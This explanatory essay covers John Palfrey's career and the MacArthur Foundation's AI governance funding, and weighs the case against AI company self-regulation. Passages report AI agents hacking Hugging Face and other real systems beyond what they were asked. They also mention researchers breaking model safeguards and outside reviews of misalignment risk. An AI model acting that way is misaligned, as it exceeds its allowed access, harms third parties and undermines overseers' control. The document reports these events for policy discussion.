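# John Palfrey and the MacArthur Foundation's funding of AI governance

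## Palfrey's career and his research on governing the internet

John Palfrey is an American legal scholar who has been president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large grant-giving charity in Chicago, since September 2019. Under him the foundation funds research, journalism and campaigning meant to give the public a say over artificial intelligence. He came to the subject from internet law. From 2002 to 2008 he was executive director of the Berkman Center for Internet & Society, Harvard's research centre on the law and politics of the internet, and he joined the faculty of Harvard Law School in 2003. He then ran Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts, from 2012 to 2019. He still teaches a course called Technology and the Public Interest at Harvard Law School each winter. He wrote in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (2026) that the course and MacArthur's AI grants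 share the core theme of putting people at the centre of whatever AI brings.

MacArthur is a private foundation, a charity that makes grants from an invested endowment and has no customers or voters to answer to. The money came from John D. MacArthur, an insurance and property magnate who died in 1978. The endowment was worth $9.2 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the foundation announced that it would raise its giving to at least six percent of the endowment, or about $550 million a year based on the 2024 figure. Much of that goes to civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions, universities and campaign groups.

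In his research at Harvard, Palfrey repeatedly studied who can govern a technology, and for years he saw a leading role for technology companies. He now writes that these companies will not regulate themselves.

### What the OpenNet Initiative found

Palfrey helped to lead the OpenNet Initiative, a research project that tested what people in different countries could and could not open online. Early writers on the internet had often expected that governments would be unable to control it, and the project checked whether this was true. Berkman ran it with the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and a security research group at Cambridge, and the Oxford Internet Institute joined later. Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues published the first systematic global results in *Access Denied* (2008). A $3 million grant from MacArthur covered most of the cost, so Palfrey was the foundation's grantee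 a decade before he became its president.

The researchers drew up two lists of websites for each country. One list, mostly in English, was the same everywhere and covered material that governments block, such as human rights, opposition parties, pornography, gambling and tools for getting round censorship. The other contained sites that were sensitive in that country. Software running inside the country then tried to open every address. The testers used several internet providers where it made sense, and they repeated the tests over days and weeks because a single failure might only mean a bad connection. They also ran further diagnostics to distinguish ordinary faults from deliberate blocking. Some of this work was dangerous. In the former Soviet republics, members of the team were harassed and arrested, and one died in what Palfrey called questionable circumstances.

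In 2006 they tested forty countries and reported filtering in 26, though their own table lists 24 as confirmed and two, Belarus and Kazakhstan, as suspected. The share can't be applied to the whole world, because the team mostly chose places that journalists, human rights groups or its own researchers already suspected. Nor did it claim to have proved that the other fourteen were free of filtering. But the tests did show that governments could filter the internet, and in very different ways. China blocked a wide range of topics at several levels of the network. Singapore blocked a handful of pornographic sites. Tunisia disguised its blocking as an ordinary browser error. Pakistan, trying to block a single Baloch site, also cut off more than 52,000 others on the same server.

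A second volume, *Access Controlled*, followed in 2010. Palfrey wrote in *Local Nets on a Global Network* (2010) that the project covered roughly 70 states, more than three dozen of which were filtering the internet. *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* (Clark, Faris and colleagues, 2017) reviewed a decade and a half of this research, which by then covered 75 countries, and reported that censors were getting more sophisticated.

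Palfrey concluded that the early theorists were wrong, and that a state that spends enough money and effort can control a large part of what its citizens do online. Skilled users can get round the filters, as the overseer of Saudi Arabia's system admitted, but Palfrey expected that many people would never try. His second conclusion, which matters more for what came later, was that governments have to work through companies to control the internet. Hardly any states own the whole network, so they make private internet providers do the blocking, often as a condition of a licence. Several also ran filtering software from American firms.

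### Palfrey's early view of company codes

This put the companies in a difficult position. In *Catalysts for corporate responsibility in cyberspace* (2007), an op-ed, Palfrey and his fellow internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain described cases from the time. Yahoo had given Chinese authorities information about a journalist, which allegedly led to his imprisonment. Microsoft's blogging service rejected the word "democracy" in a blog's title as profanity. Google ran a Chinese search engine on which a search for pictures of Tiananmen Square did not show the man in front of a tank. These cases raised the question of what a company should do when local police ask for something that its home country would regard as a violation of human rights.

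Palfrey argued that the companies should write their own rules together. In a 2007 book chapter, *Reluctant Gatekeepers*, he called industry self-regulation the "most desirable" solution. Under self-regulation, companies set and police their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. In his *Submission to the Workshop on Internet Governance* (2004), Palfrey had already told a United Nations telecoms agency that, wherever it could work, governments should defer to "peer production of governance", with central authority as the second option. By this he meant rules that emerge from the network's participants.

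Palfrey opposed starting with legislation, mostly for practical reasons. He argued that laws would be blunt and would take so long to pass that the problem would have changed beyond recognition, and that a patchwork of national laws could make things worse. Congress was then considering the Global Online Freedom Act, which would have sharply restricted what American technology firms could do in countries like China. Palfrey and Zittrain saw merit in it but called it a "second resort", and suspected that the threat of such a law might improve firms' behaviour more than the law itself. They also didn't want scrupulous firms to leave such countries, since less scrupulous ones would take their place.

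Palfrey favoured voluntary codes, but he wanted either a law that put the code into force or an institution to monitor and enforce it, with members who had no financial stake in the outcome. His model was the Sullivan Principles, a code for companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. He and Zittrain compared self-regulation to a fox guarding a chicken coop. Firms could opt out and gain an unfair advantage over the signatories, and at any time the signatories could weaken the arrangement or it could collapse. Palfrey and Zittrain proposed giving the industry's consensus the force of law over time.

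The censorship problem was unusual because governments demanded the harmful act, and a common code was partly a way for companies to resist them. Someone could favour a code for that purpose and still doubt that companies will restrain themselves when their own products cause the harm.

Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Vodafone and TeliaSonera negotiated the code with human rights groups, investors and academics, including a Berkman team. The talks produced the Global Network Initiative in October 2008. Its members promise to protect users' free expression and privacy against government demands, and they submit to outside assessment. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the only companies to join at the start. Other companies could carry on as before, the opt-out problem Palfrey and Zittrain had described a year earlier.

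### The 2008 task force on child safety

Palfrey's next large project was the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, which he chaired in 2008. It examined whether technology could protect children on social networks. The task force grew out of a January 2008 agreement between MySpace, then a leading social network, and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. According to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report on Enhancing Child Safety*, 29 organisations took part. The membership list shows that 19 were companies, including Facebook, Google and MySpace. Some of the other companies sold identity checks, and almost all the members had a stake in the outcome.

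Many of the law-enforcement officials who had pushed for the group wanted age verification, as the Associated Press reported in Education Week's *Internet Fears Seen as Overblown* (2009), but they did not get it. In the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), the group's academic advisers reviewed the American research and concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other children, were the most frequent threats. Sexual predation by adults remained a concern, but the known cases typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A child's family life and state of mind predicted danger better than which website the child used.

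A separate board of technologists reviewed 40 products that vendors and others had submitted. The board was cautiously optimistic about many but noted that nearly all raised privacy and security problems. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology or set of technologies, and recommended a mixture of tools, parental oversight, education, social services, policing and sound policies at the companies.

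Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), written by a task force member who opposed mandatory age checks, quotes the report's reasoning on them at length. Age verification works tolerably well for alcohol sales because adults want to prove who they are and public records can confirm it. Minors have few such records. A system that can only confirm adults may keep children out of an adult site, but it cannot create a space reserved for children. An adult who wanted to approach a child would also be unlikely to identify himself truthfully.

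The report angered several attorneys general. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had called for the task force, according to Scientific American's *Social networking pedophilia*, grudgingly welcomed the report as a step forward. But in *CT Attorney General Calls Social Networking Report "Step Forward"* (2009), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, he objected that the task force had downplayed the threat from predators by relying on outdated or inadequate research, and had offered no specific plan for using the technology. He noted that MySpace alone had removed more than 50,000 profiles of registered sex offenders. South Carolina's attorney general, Henry McMaster, withdrew from the group working on the problem, complaining of a "false sense of security".

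Collier (2009), a member of the task force, defended it in *AG says ISTTF 'creates false sense of security'*. She wrote that the advisers had gathered everything published up to 2008, and that if criminal data were missing, it was because the police had not released them. Both sides had a point. The task force acknowledged that much of the research on criminal cases was older than social networks, but Blumenthal's 50,000 profiles show only that offenders had accounts, not how many approached a child.

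Lawmakers have since turned to age checks despite the task force's doubts. *Age Assurance Online*, from KGI, a policy institute at Georgetown University, lists American states, Australia, Britain and the EU among those adopting them. The tools also seem to have improved. An Australian government trial concluded that age checks can work privately and effectively, according to *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*, by the trade publication Biometric Update. This doesn't quite refute the 2008 argument, since keeping a child off a service is easier than keeping a dishonest adult out of a children's space. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the task force's work that age checks could never be useful.

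### *Born Digital* and *Interop*

Palfrey made a similar argument in *Born Digital*, which he wrote with Urs Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar, and published in 2008, with a revised edition in 2016. The book is about "digital natives", people born after 1980 who had grown up with digital technology and knew how to use it. On privacy, Palfrey and Gasser worried less about any single embarrassing photograph than about how much information accumulates. A child's digital file starts to grow before the child has any say in it, many companies hold pieces of it, and nobody can take it back. They saw the same problem with identity. A teenager could experiment with how she presented herself online more freely than her grandmother ever could, but she had less control over how strangers saw her, because they could still find the old versions. On safety, they thought that the internet had mostly moved existing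 dangers online rather than created new ones.

Palfrey and Gasser wanted parents and teachers to act first, by learning how the technology worked and talking to children about it. They wanted companies to behave responsibly and give users clearer control over their information, and they saw punitive law as a last resort. They made an exception for Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They thought this protection was too broad where children's safety was concerned, and argued that it should not stop parents from suing a social network for negligence.

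The main criticism of the book's central idea is that "digital natives" are not really a group. Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in 2008 and found that young people's skills and habits varied far too much for them to be considered a distinct generation. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai surveyed American first-year students and found that those with better-educated parents tended to be more skilled online. Palfrey and Gasser had anticipated some of this criticism. They called digital natives a population rather than a generation because so many young people had no access. That distinction accounts for young people who are offline, but not for the large differences among those who are online. Palfrey seems to have taken the criticism well, since he and Hargittai published a book together in 2025, *Wired Wisdom*, about older people and the internet.

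*Interop*, which Palfrey and Gasser published in 2012, is about interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange information and use it. Interoperability allows an email sent from one provider to reach a customer of another. They divided it into four layers. The machines and software have to connect; the receiving system has to be able to read the data; the people involved have to be willing and able to work together; and their institutions, including the law, have to allow it. Two hospitals with compatible software might still fail to share a patient's record because their doctors describe the same illness differently, or because privacy rules forbid the transfer.

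Palfrey and Gasser thought that more connection isn't always better. Every link is another way in for an intruder and another place for personal data to leak. Common standards can also make systems more alike, and once everyone depends on a standard, it becomes very hard to replace, even when something better exists. Palfrey and Gasser therefore looked for the right amount of interoperability in each case, and they generally expected private firms to find it sooner than officials would. They wanted government to step in where the market failed to deliver it, for instance where a dominant firm had reason to keep rivals out, or where the public stakes were high, as with health records. Besides dictating a standard, a government could bring the firms together, use its power as a large customer, or enforce competition law, and they wanted it to choose the tool to fit the problem.

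## Why Palfrey says AI companies cannot regulate themselves

In 2007 Palfrey wanted technology companies to write their own code of conduct first, with the law to follow. By 2023 he wanted the law to come first. No single text contains his whole case against self-regulation of AI, but three pieces fit together as an argument:

1. In the 1990s the United States chose not to regulate the internet and passed Section 230, and serious harm followed. Palfrey argued this on 12 November 2023 in an op-ed for The Hill, *Underregulating tech is a relic of the 90s*.
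2. Technology companies have promised to regulate themselves ever since, and have failed to do it. This comes from *Future Problem-Solving* (2025), his essay in the summer 2025 issue of the journal *Dædalus*.
3. They will go on failing, because they "have a different set of incentives". Palfrey wrote this on his blog on 30 November 2026.

In the same blog post, he concluded that there must be "publicly-supported limits on what companies can do", and that more than one country should commit to them. He also wanted civil and criminal liability for those who release a technology they have reason to know could harm people.

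The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The first two describe the past, and an AI company could reply that it will do better than the social networks did. That reply is much weaker if the earlier promises failed because of incentives that AI companies share.

### The 1990s and Section 230

In his op-ed, Palfrey blamed a "cyberlibertarian" belief that digital technology deserved different treatment from everything before it. Politicians also feared that rules would stifle innovation and make America lose its lead. Congress passed Section 230 while these views were common, and Palfrey held the law responsible for leaving women, children and people of colour more exposed to sexual harassment, revenge porn, voter suppression and eating disorders. He expected AI to make these harms worse and asked Congress to close the law's "most dangerous loophole", but he didn't say which one he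 meant.

There is a good case for Section 230. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Services that moderated posts therefore faced a greater legal risk than those that did not. Section 230 removed that penalty, and it also let small sites host other people's posts without having a lawyer read each one. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is as sceptical of self-regulation as Palfrey, but in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) she credits the internet legislation of that period with an extraordinary run of invention and growth. The op-ed also overstates what repeal could do. Much of the material that encourages eating disorders is lawful speech, and nobody could sue a platform for simply hosting it even if Section 230 were repealed.

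The comparison with AI is looser than Palfrey suggests. Section 230 covers only what other people post, but a chatbot generates its own answers, so its maker has a weaker claim to protection than a social network does. Congress may not need to repeal anything to make AI developers liable, so the history is more useful as a warning against giving them new legal immunity.

In the op-ed, Palfrey mainly proposed testing AI systems before release. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, and Palfrey wanted Congress to turn its testing requirements into law. He cited researchers who had easily broken the safeguards on AI systems and found that even a well-meant change, such as adapting a model to tutor children, could weaken them. He was right to want a statute, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Palfrey's essay that summer still listed the order among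 the building blocks "in place".

### Does the social media record carry over?

In *Dædalus* Palfrey described three decades of American inaction. He wrote that the industry's promises to regulate itself and to give communities a part in designing its products had "not come to fruition", but he thought they could serve as "a sort of reverse roadmap" for AI. He did not list the promises or cite any of the "decades of data" that, according to his November 2026 post, prove self-regulation insufficient. One example from his own career is the 2008 code on censorship and privacy, which only three companies joined at the start. Griffin saw the pattern beginning again in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. She called these a "handshake agreement" because they had no penalties and no watchdog.

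AI companies do differ from social networks, though. Much of the harm on social networks came from what users did to each other, and it built up over years. AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results and often ask for regulation, as Palfrey noted in 2023. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is close to the path from voluntary code to law that Palfrey and Zittrain proposed in 2007.

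So voluntary codes can be useful first drafts. But the state laws mostly require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is some way short of the limits Palfrey wants.

### How his view of extreme risk moved

In the 2025 essay, Palfrey wrote, "I do not engage the existential questions associated with the technology," meaning the possibility that AI could end human existence. He called those questions worthy of attention and well covered elsewhere, and the essay was about philanthropy, so leaving them out was hardly a dismissal. The dangers he did discuss were ones like bias against people who are already marginalised.

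Events in 2026 brought extreme risk into his own writing. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited that attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees.
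- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

Palfrey responded the next day in *Holding up more voices in this big week* (2026). He called three ideas "all sound": outside verification of the methods that keep AI aligned with human intentions, some limits on technical development, and international cooperation, perhaps including treaties. These closely follow Amodei's three steps. But he took the words of the people proposing these ideas with "a very big grain of salt" because their companies had mostly just charged ahead.

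He also asked who else deserved to be heard. He first suggested Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and sits on MacArthur's board. He added his old co-author Urs Gasser with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, the legal scholar Martha Minow, and Catherine Bracy of the campaign group TechEquity. Some of these people are close to him, but he also invited readers to add names, and they offered dozens. He did not say whether the people on his list agreed with the three ideas, or what should happen if they didn't.

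In a year, Palfrey had gone from leaving extreme risk to others to endorsing measures designed for it. He has not said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. In a November post, he suspected that each new executive who warns of runaway AI is trying to convince people that their company's technology is as advanced as its rivals'. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) similarly calls the warnings a "misdirection play" to put off regulation. Palfrey and Barrett may be right about the motive, but the warnings could still be true. Palfrey's reassurance in the same post that "we are not yet out of control" also fits poorly with what happened in July, when the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

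### Incentives, and what Anthropic did in 2026

Few people dispute that commercial pressure pushes AI companies towards risk. Amodei wrote that it can cause a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. It is harder to say whether the pressure defeats every attempt at self-restraint, as Palfrey's "They don't, and they won't" implies.

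Anthropic is a good test of self-regulation because it had made an unusually firm promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced hard commitments in its safety plans with public goals that it calls "nonbinding" and grades itself on. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

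This is almost exactly what Palfrey's third premise predicts. It also supports his conclusion, because a company that can't stop alone could still stop under a rule that binds its competitors. Barrett is less forgiving and thinks Amodei should simply slow down his own company. Amodei did so to some extent. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

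Anthropic also accepted outside criticism by letting METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review its August 2026 report on the risks of its own systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic would probably have blocked or redacted these criticisms if it had only wanted a favourable review.

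For a second review, published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company conceded that it might plausibly have passed that mark, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

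In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which the company's first search had missed. Staff found the relevant records while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Palfrey's claim, as worded, is therefore too strong. AI companies do sometimes restrain themselves and submit to scrutiny. But they set the terms and can change them, as the abandoned pause commitment shows. A legal duty would fix this problem, but it could require outside verification before anyone knows how to do it well. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

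### Limits and liability

Palfrey gives little detail about the limits. "Publicly-supported" could mean that voters approve of them or that governments impose them. He cites the November 2026 elections as proof that Americans worry about data centres, unchecked AI development and their jobs, but he does not say whether Congress, a new agency, the states or an international body would set the limits.

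The choice matters because he concedes that officials "too often do not have the technical skill or know-how" to shape AI effectively. In *Dædalus*, he proposed funding civil society to give it more say. This might give officials better advice, but somebody in government would still have to judge it. According to Leicht in *Locked Down*, the US administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model only after long negotiations, in which the company explained how its software for blocking dangerous requests worked. It is encouraging that officials could press a developer hard over safeguards without a settled licensing system, but worrying that they relied on that developer to explain them.

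Liability requires less of regulators, since a court can judge the damage after it happens. To see how it could change a decision, suppose a developer can release a risky model now or spend three more months testing it, which would cost $200 million in lost profit. Releasing now carries a 1 in 100 chance of $50 billion in damage to outsiders, and testing cuts that chance to 1 in 1,000. The delay therefore prevents $450 million of expected damage for $200 million, so society should want the developer to wait. The developer makes more money by releasing now if it will never have to pay for the damage, but does better by waiting if it must pay for all of it.

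But damages only deter a developer that can pay them. If the developer is worth $10 billion, a court can take no more than that, so waiting saves it only $90 million in expected damages and it releases the model anyway. This is perhaps the best argument for the criminal liability Palfrey proposes, because an executive can still go to prison if the company goes bankrupt.

His wording might also let a developer lower its legal risk by testing less. In American law, people usually have "reason to know" something when facts they already have point to it, and the phrase does not by itself oblige them to investigate. The compulsory testing that Palfrey asked for in 2023 would stop developers from cutting back on tests, so both proposals are needed. He hasn't said whether developers should pay for all the harm their models cause or only for harm caused by their carelessness, or how they would share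 the blame with someone who misuses a model.

### The fear that rivals will race ahead

The usual objection to any national limit is that another country, normally China, will carry on without one. Palfrey answers in his November post that it is a mistake to call any outcome "inevitable", or to do something merely because others will do it otherwise. This is sound ethics, but it doesn't address the practical worry that a less careful rival might build the dangerous system anyway and everyone would live with the result. Palfrey took that sort of worry seriously in 2007, when he argued against scrupulous firms pulling out of countries that censored the internet.

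He gave a fuller answer in *Countering the AI Arms Race*, an essay for an anthology that Harding, Turobov and Coyle (2026) and other contributors published at Cambridge in June. The contributors warn that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Palfrey argued that countries have already cooperated on AI. The G20 group of large economies adopted principles for it in 2019, and France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI a year later. He also cited climate policy, where foundations and governments jointly supported the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He doubted that American legal norms were enough to guide the world, given the country's uneven record of protecting children and marginalised communities from new technology.

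These examples show that governments can agree on principles and share the cost of research, but in none of them did a country give up a technology that it expected to bring a decisive advantage. Palfrey gives a better answer in his post of 13 September, where he accepts that a competitor could race ahead to a permanent lead and supports treaties to remove that risk. Amodei warns that it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian governments comply, and Palfrey does not discuss how to do this or what the United States should do if other countries refuse to sign.

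### AI, democracy and the supply of news

The public needs to know what AI companies are doing if it is to support limits on AI. Palfrey worries that AI is making this harder. In his annual president's essay, *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future* (2026), he wrote that information systems are starting to crumble and that AI commonly produces "deepfakes, disinformation, and plagiarism". He also sees "boundless potential" in AI, but fears that the most addictive or most profitable system will win.

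Palfrey therefore treats journalism as part of the foundation's work on technology. In *Collective Action for the First Amendment* (2026), he called reliable information the "connective tissue" of everything MacArthur does, including its work on emerging technologies. He argued that when a community loses its news, rumour replaces it and officials face less scrutiny. MacArthur helped launch Press Forward, a national coalition of funders that supports local news. It had 48 chapters by October 2026, according to Palfrey's *Democracy* (2026).

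Palfrey offers no evidence that stronger local news leads to better decisions about AI. The claim seems plausible for data centres, since a local reporter can attend the council meeting that approves one and find out who will pay for the electricity. But she can't find out what an unreleased model did during testing, which METR could do only because Anthropic gave it access.

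## How MacArthur funds AI governance

MacArthur's main AI programme, Technology in the Public Interest, pays people outside AI companies to test AI systems, and pays others to turn the findings into law. The foundation funded similar work for years before the programme had a strategy. Its public grant record, *Data & Society Research Institute*, lists a $400,000 award to that New York think tank in 2014 for a study of "intelligent systems", programs that made decisions in place of human managers in fields such as medicine and finance.

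### How the programme narrowed to AI

The programme adopted its first strategy in 2020. Eric Sears, who directs the programme, and Leah Castleberry, one of its officers, write in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI* that the people working on these problems did not think of themselves as a field at the time. MacArthur set out to build the field by supporting researchers, campaigners, lawyers and community organisers, and helping them meet and work together.

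In June 2022 the MacArthur Foundation's programme still covered technology in general. Its web page, *Technology in the Public Interest*, gave the goal as advancing "equity and justice" and listed surveillance, online hatred and misinformation alongside AI. A new five-year strategy deals almost entirely with AI. The current version of the page gives the goal as strengthening "democratic oversight" of AI, with evaluation and auditing as the main tools.

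Sears and Castleberry distinguish evaluations, which broadly assess how well and how safely a system performs, from audits, which usually check it against a defined standard or regulation. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients get extra care. An evaluator might find that it overlooks poorer patients who are just as ill as the ones it picks. An auditor could call that a violation only if a rule already limited such disparities.

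MacArthur funds researchers who develop methods for evaluating and auditing AI, policy groups that help write AI laws and press for their enforcement, and networks of practitioners who try to improve how institutions in fields such as health and education use AI. These networks could be useful even if no law passes, since a hospital can refuse to buy software that fails a test.

Grants can pay an evaluator's salary but can't give her access to a company's records. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's consent. Research on the most advanced models therefore depends on the policy groups winning a legal right of access. Software that hospitals and schools already use is easier to examine because the buyers can help.

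The programme is also exploring two newer subjects. One is AI's role in national security and geopolitics, where its grantees include the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge. The project's director, Verity Harding, helped produce the anthology that carried Palfrey's essay on the AI arms race. The other subject is linguistic diversity. Palfrey (2025) argued in *Returning to Fundamental Truths, Building an Inclusive Future* that AI could let people use their devices in languages that technology has served badly.

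### The size and type of grants

Whenever possible, the programme gives general operating support, which a charity can spend as it sees fit. The Ford Foundation mostly does the same with its AI grantees. A Ford spokesperson said the aim was to let groups adapt and plan for the long term (Beasley, 2023, *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*). Such grants also suit American tax law, which penalises a private foundation for earmarking money for lobbying but lets it give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

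Data & Society, an established grantee, received 14 awards worth $4.76 million between 2014 and 2024, though not all of the money came from this programme. Four general support awards made up $3.3 million of the total. The smallest award was $2,000, to attend a meeting. The MacArthur Foundation's *New America Foundation* lists similar core grants for the technology and democracy work of New America, a Washington think tank that is also an established grantee.

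| Year | Recipient | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Data & Society | $400,000 | 2 years | $200,000 |
| 2018 | Data & Society | $600,000 | 2 years | $300,000 |
| 2020 | Data & Society | $900,000 | 3 years | $300,000 |
| 2023 | New America | $900,000 | 2 years | $450,000 |
| 2024 | Data & Society | $1.4 million | 3 years | $467,000 |
| 2025 | New America | $1.7 million | 2 years | $850,000 |

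These sums are large for a think tank, but the 2024 award to Data & Society is less than 0.1 percent of MacArthur's planned annual giving.

MacArthur's grants to New America also include a forerunner of its current strategy. Since 2013 it has given about $1.3 million specifically to Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology and telecoms companies on how well their policies respect free expression and privacy. The project compares what companies disclose, but an audit of an AI system should also test whether the product behaves as the company promises.

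### Following one grantee to a federal policy

Data & Society is a good case for checking whether MacArthur's grants change policy, because one of its grants was for work on a specific policy. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. In 2023 MacArthur gave Data & Society $40,000 for a year of research and policy analysis on putting the Blueprint into practice.

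That November the White House released a draft policy on how federal agencies may use AI. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the draft built on the Blueprint. Agencies would have to assess the impact of their AI systems, consult the public and give people a way to appeal against harms. The Biden administration finalized the policy in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, but kept a requirement to assess the impact of AI that the government uses for high-stakes decisions.

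MacArthur can take only a little credit for this. The Blueprint predated the grant, and the draft also drew on a risk framework from the federal standards agency, NIST. Canada had required similar assessments from its departments since 2020. Data & Society also had many other funders, and its *Funder List* names 16 for 2024 alone. Neither MacArthur's grant record nor the White House announcement connects the $40,000 to the policy.

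The general support may have mattered more. The White House put its draft out for public comment, and a charity can respond well only if it already employs people who know the subject. Companies can easily afford such people. Data & Society also had a laboratory working on methods for assessing the impact of algorithms, which agencies need once they have to carry out assessments. MacArthur probably made it a little more likely that the government would adopt rules like these and know how to apply them, but it's very hard to show that this policy would have looked different without MacArthur's money.

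After President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, Sears wrote that it went "a long way" towards addressing the civil and human rights concerns that public-interest researchers had raised. He did not attribute any part of the order to a particular grant.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), he also pointed to the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who he thought had caught policymakers' attention. Their research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition helped to persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. But Gebru founded her research institute in 2021, with $3.7 million from MacArthur and four other funders, so that money can't explain what the companies did a year earlier. The companies had also pulled back voluntarily, and Palfrey does not want the public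 to rely on that. (MacArthur helps to fund the Chronicle as well.)

### The $200 million pledge of 2023

On the day the White House released its draft policy, Vice President Kamala Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. MacArthur's partners were the Ford, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and Heising-Simons foundations, the Wallace Global Fund, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and two organisations backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund. They agreed to coordinate their grants around five priorities:

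- Protecting democracy and people's rights.
- Using AI to innovate in the public interest.
- Giving workers more power over how AI changes their jobs.
- Making AI companies and their models more transparent and accountable.
- Supporting international rules.

Much of the money does not seem to have been new. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten funders "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". Beasley likewise reported that they had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more they would spend. The joint statement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, describes its examples as "ongoing work". Harris's announcement could easily have given the impression that an extra $200 million was coming.

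None of these three announcements breaks down the total by member, so it is hard to match later grants to the pledge. MacArthur's $1.4 million for Data & Society in 2024 fits the priorities, but it followed a three-year grant from 2020 and might well have happened anyway. Omidyar Network started a $30 million AI fund, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that credited the figure to Axios and called it the first such fund from the group. The foundations had also promised to meet in 2024 to review progress.

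Even without new money, coordination could have helped the ten funders avoid paying for the same study and keep a grantee going if one of them left. They had also tied the pledge closely to the Biden administration. The Kapor Foundation wrote that the pledge was meant to work "in tandem" with Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. On the day of the pledge, Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute to write guidelines and test models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on helping American companies compete.

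The grants did not have to end with the order. A think tank that studied algorithmic discrimination for the Biden White House could take the same research to a state legislature. But a foundation can't replace the government's authority or come close to matching its budget. In Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), a senior vice president there compared the $200 million with the $32 billion, 160 times as much, that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer wanted Congress to spend on AI.

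### Current AI

Rules can stop companies from doing harmful things with AI, but they don't produce better AI. Sears argued in *Advancing Affirmative Visions of Technology Rooted in the Public Interest* that regulation mostly limits what people can do with a technology and that foundations should also support alternatives. MacArthur has since joined a much larger effort to build them.

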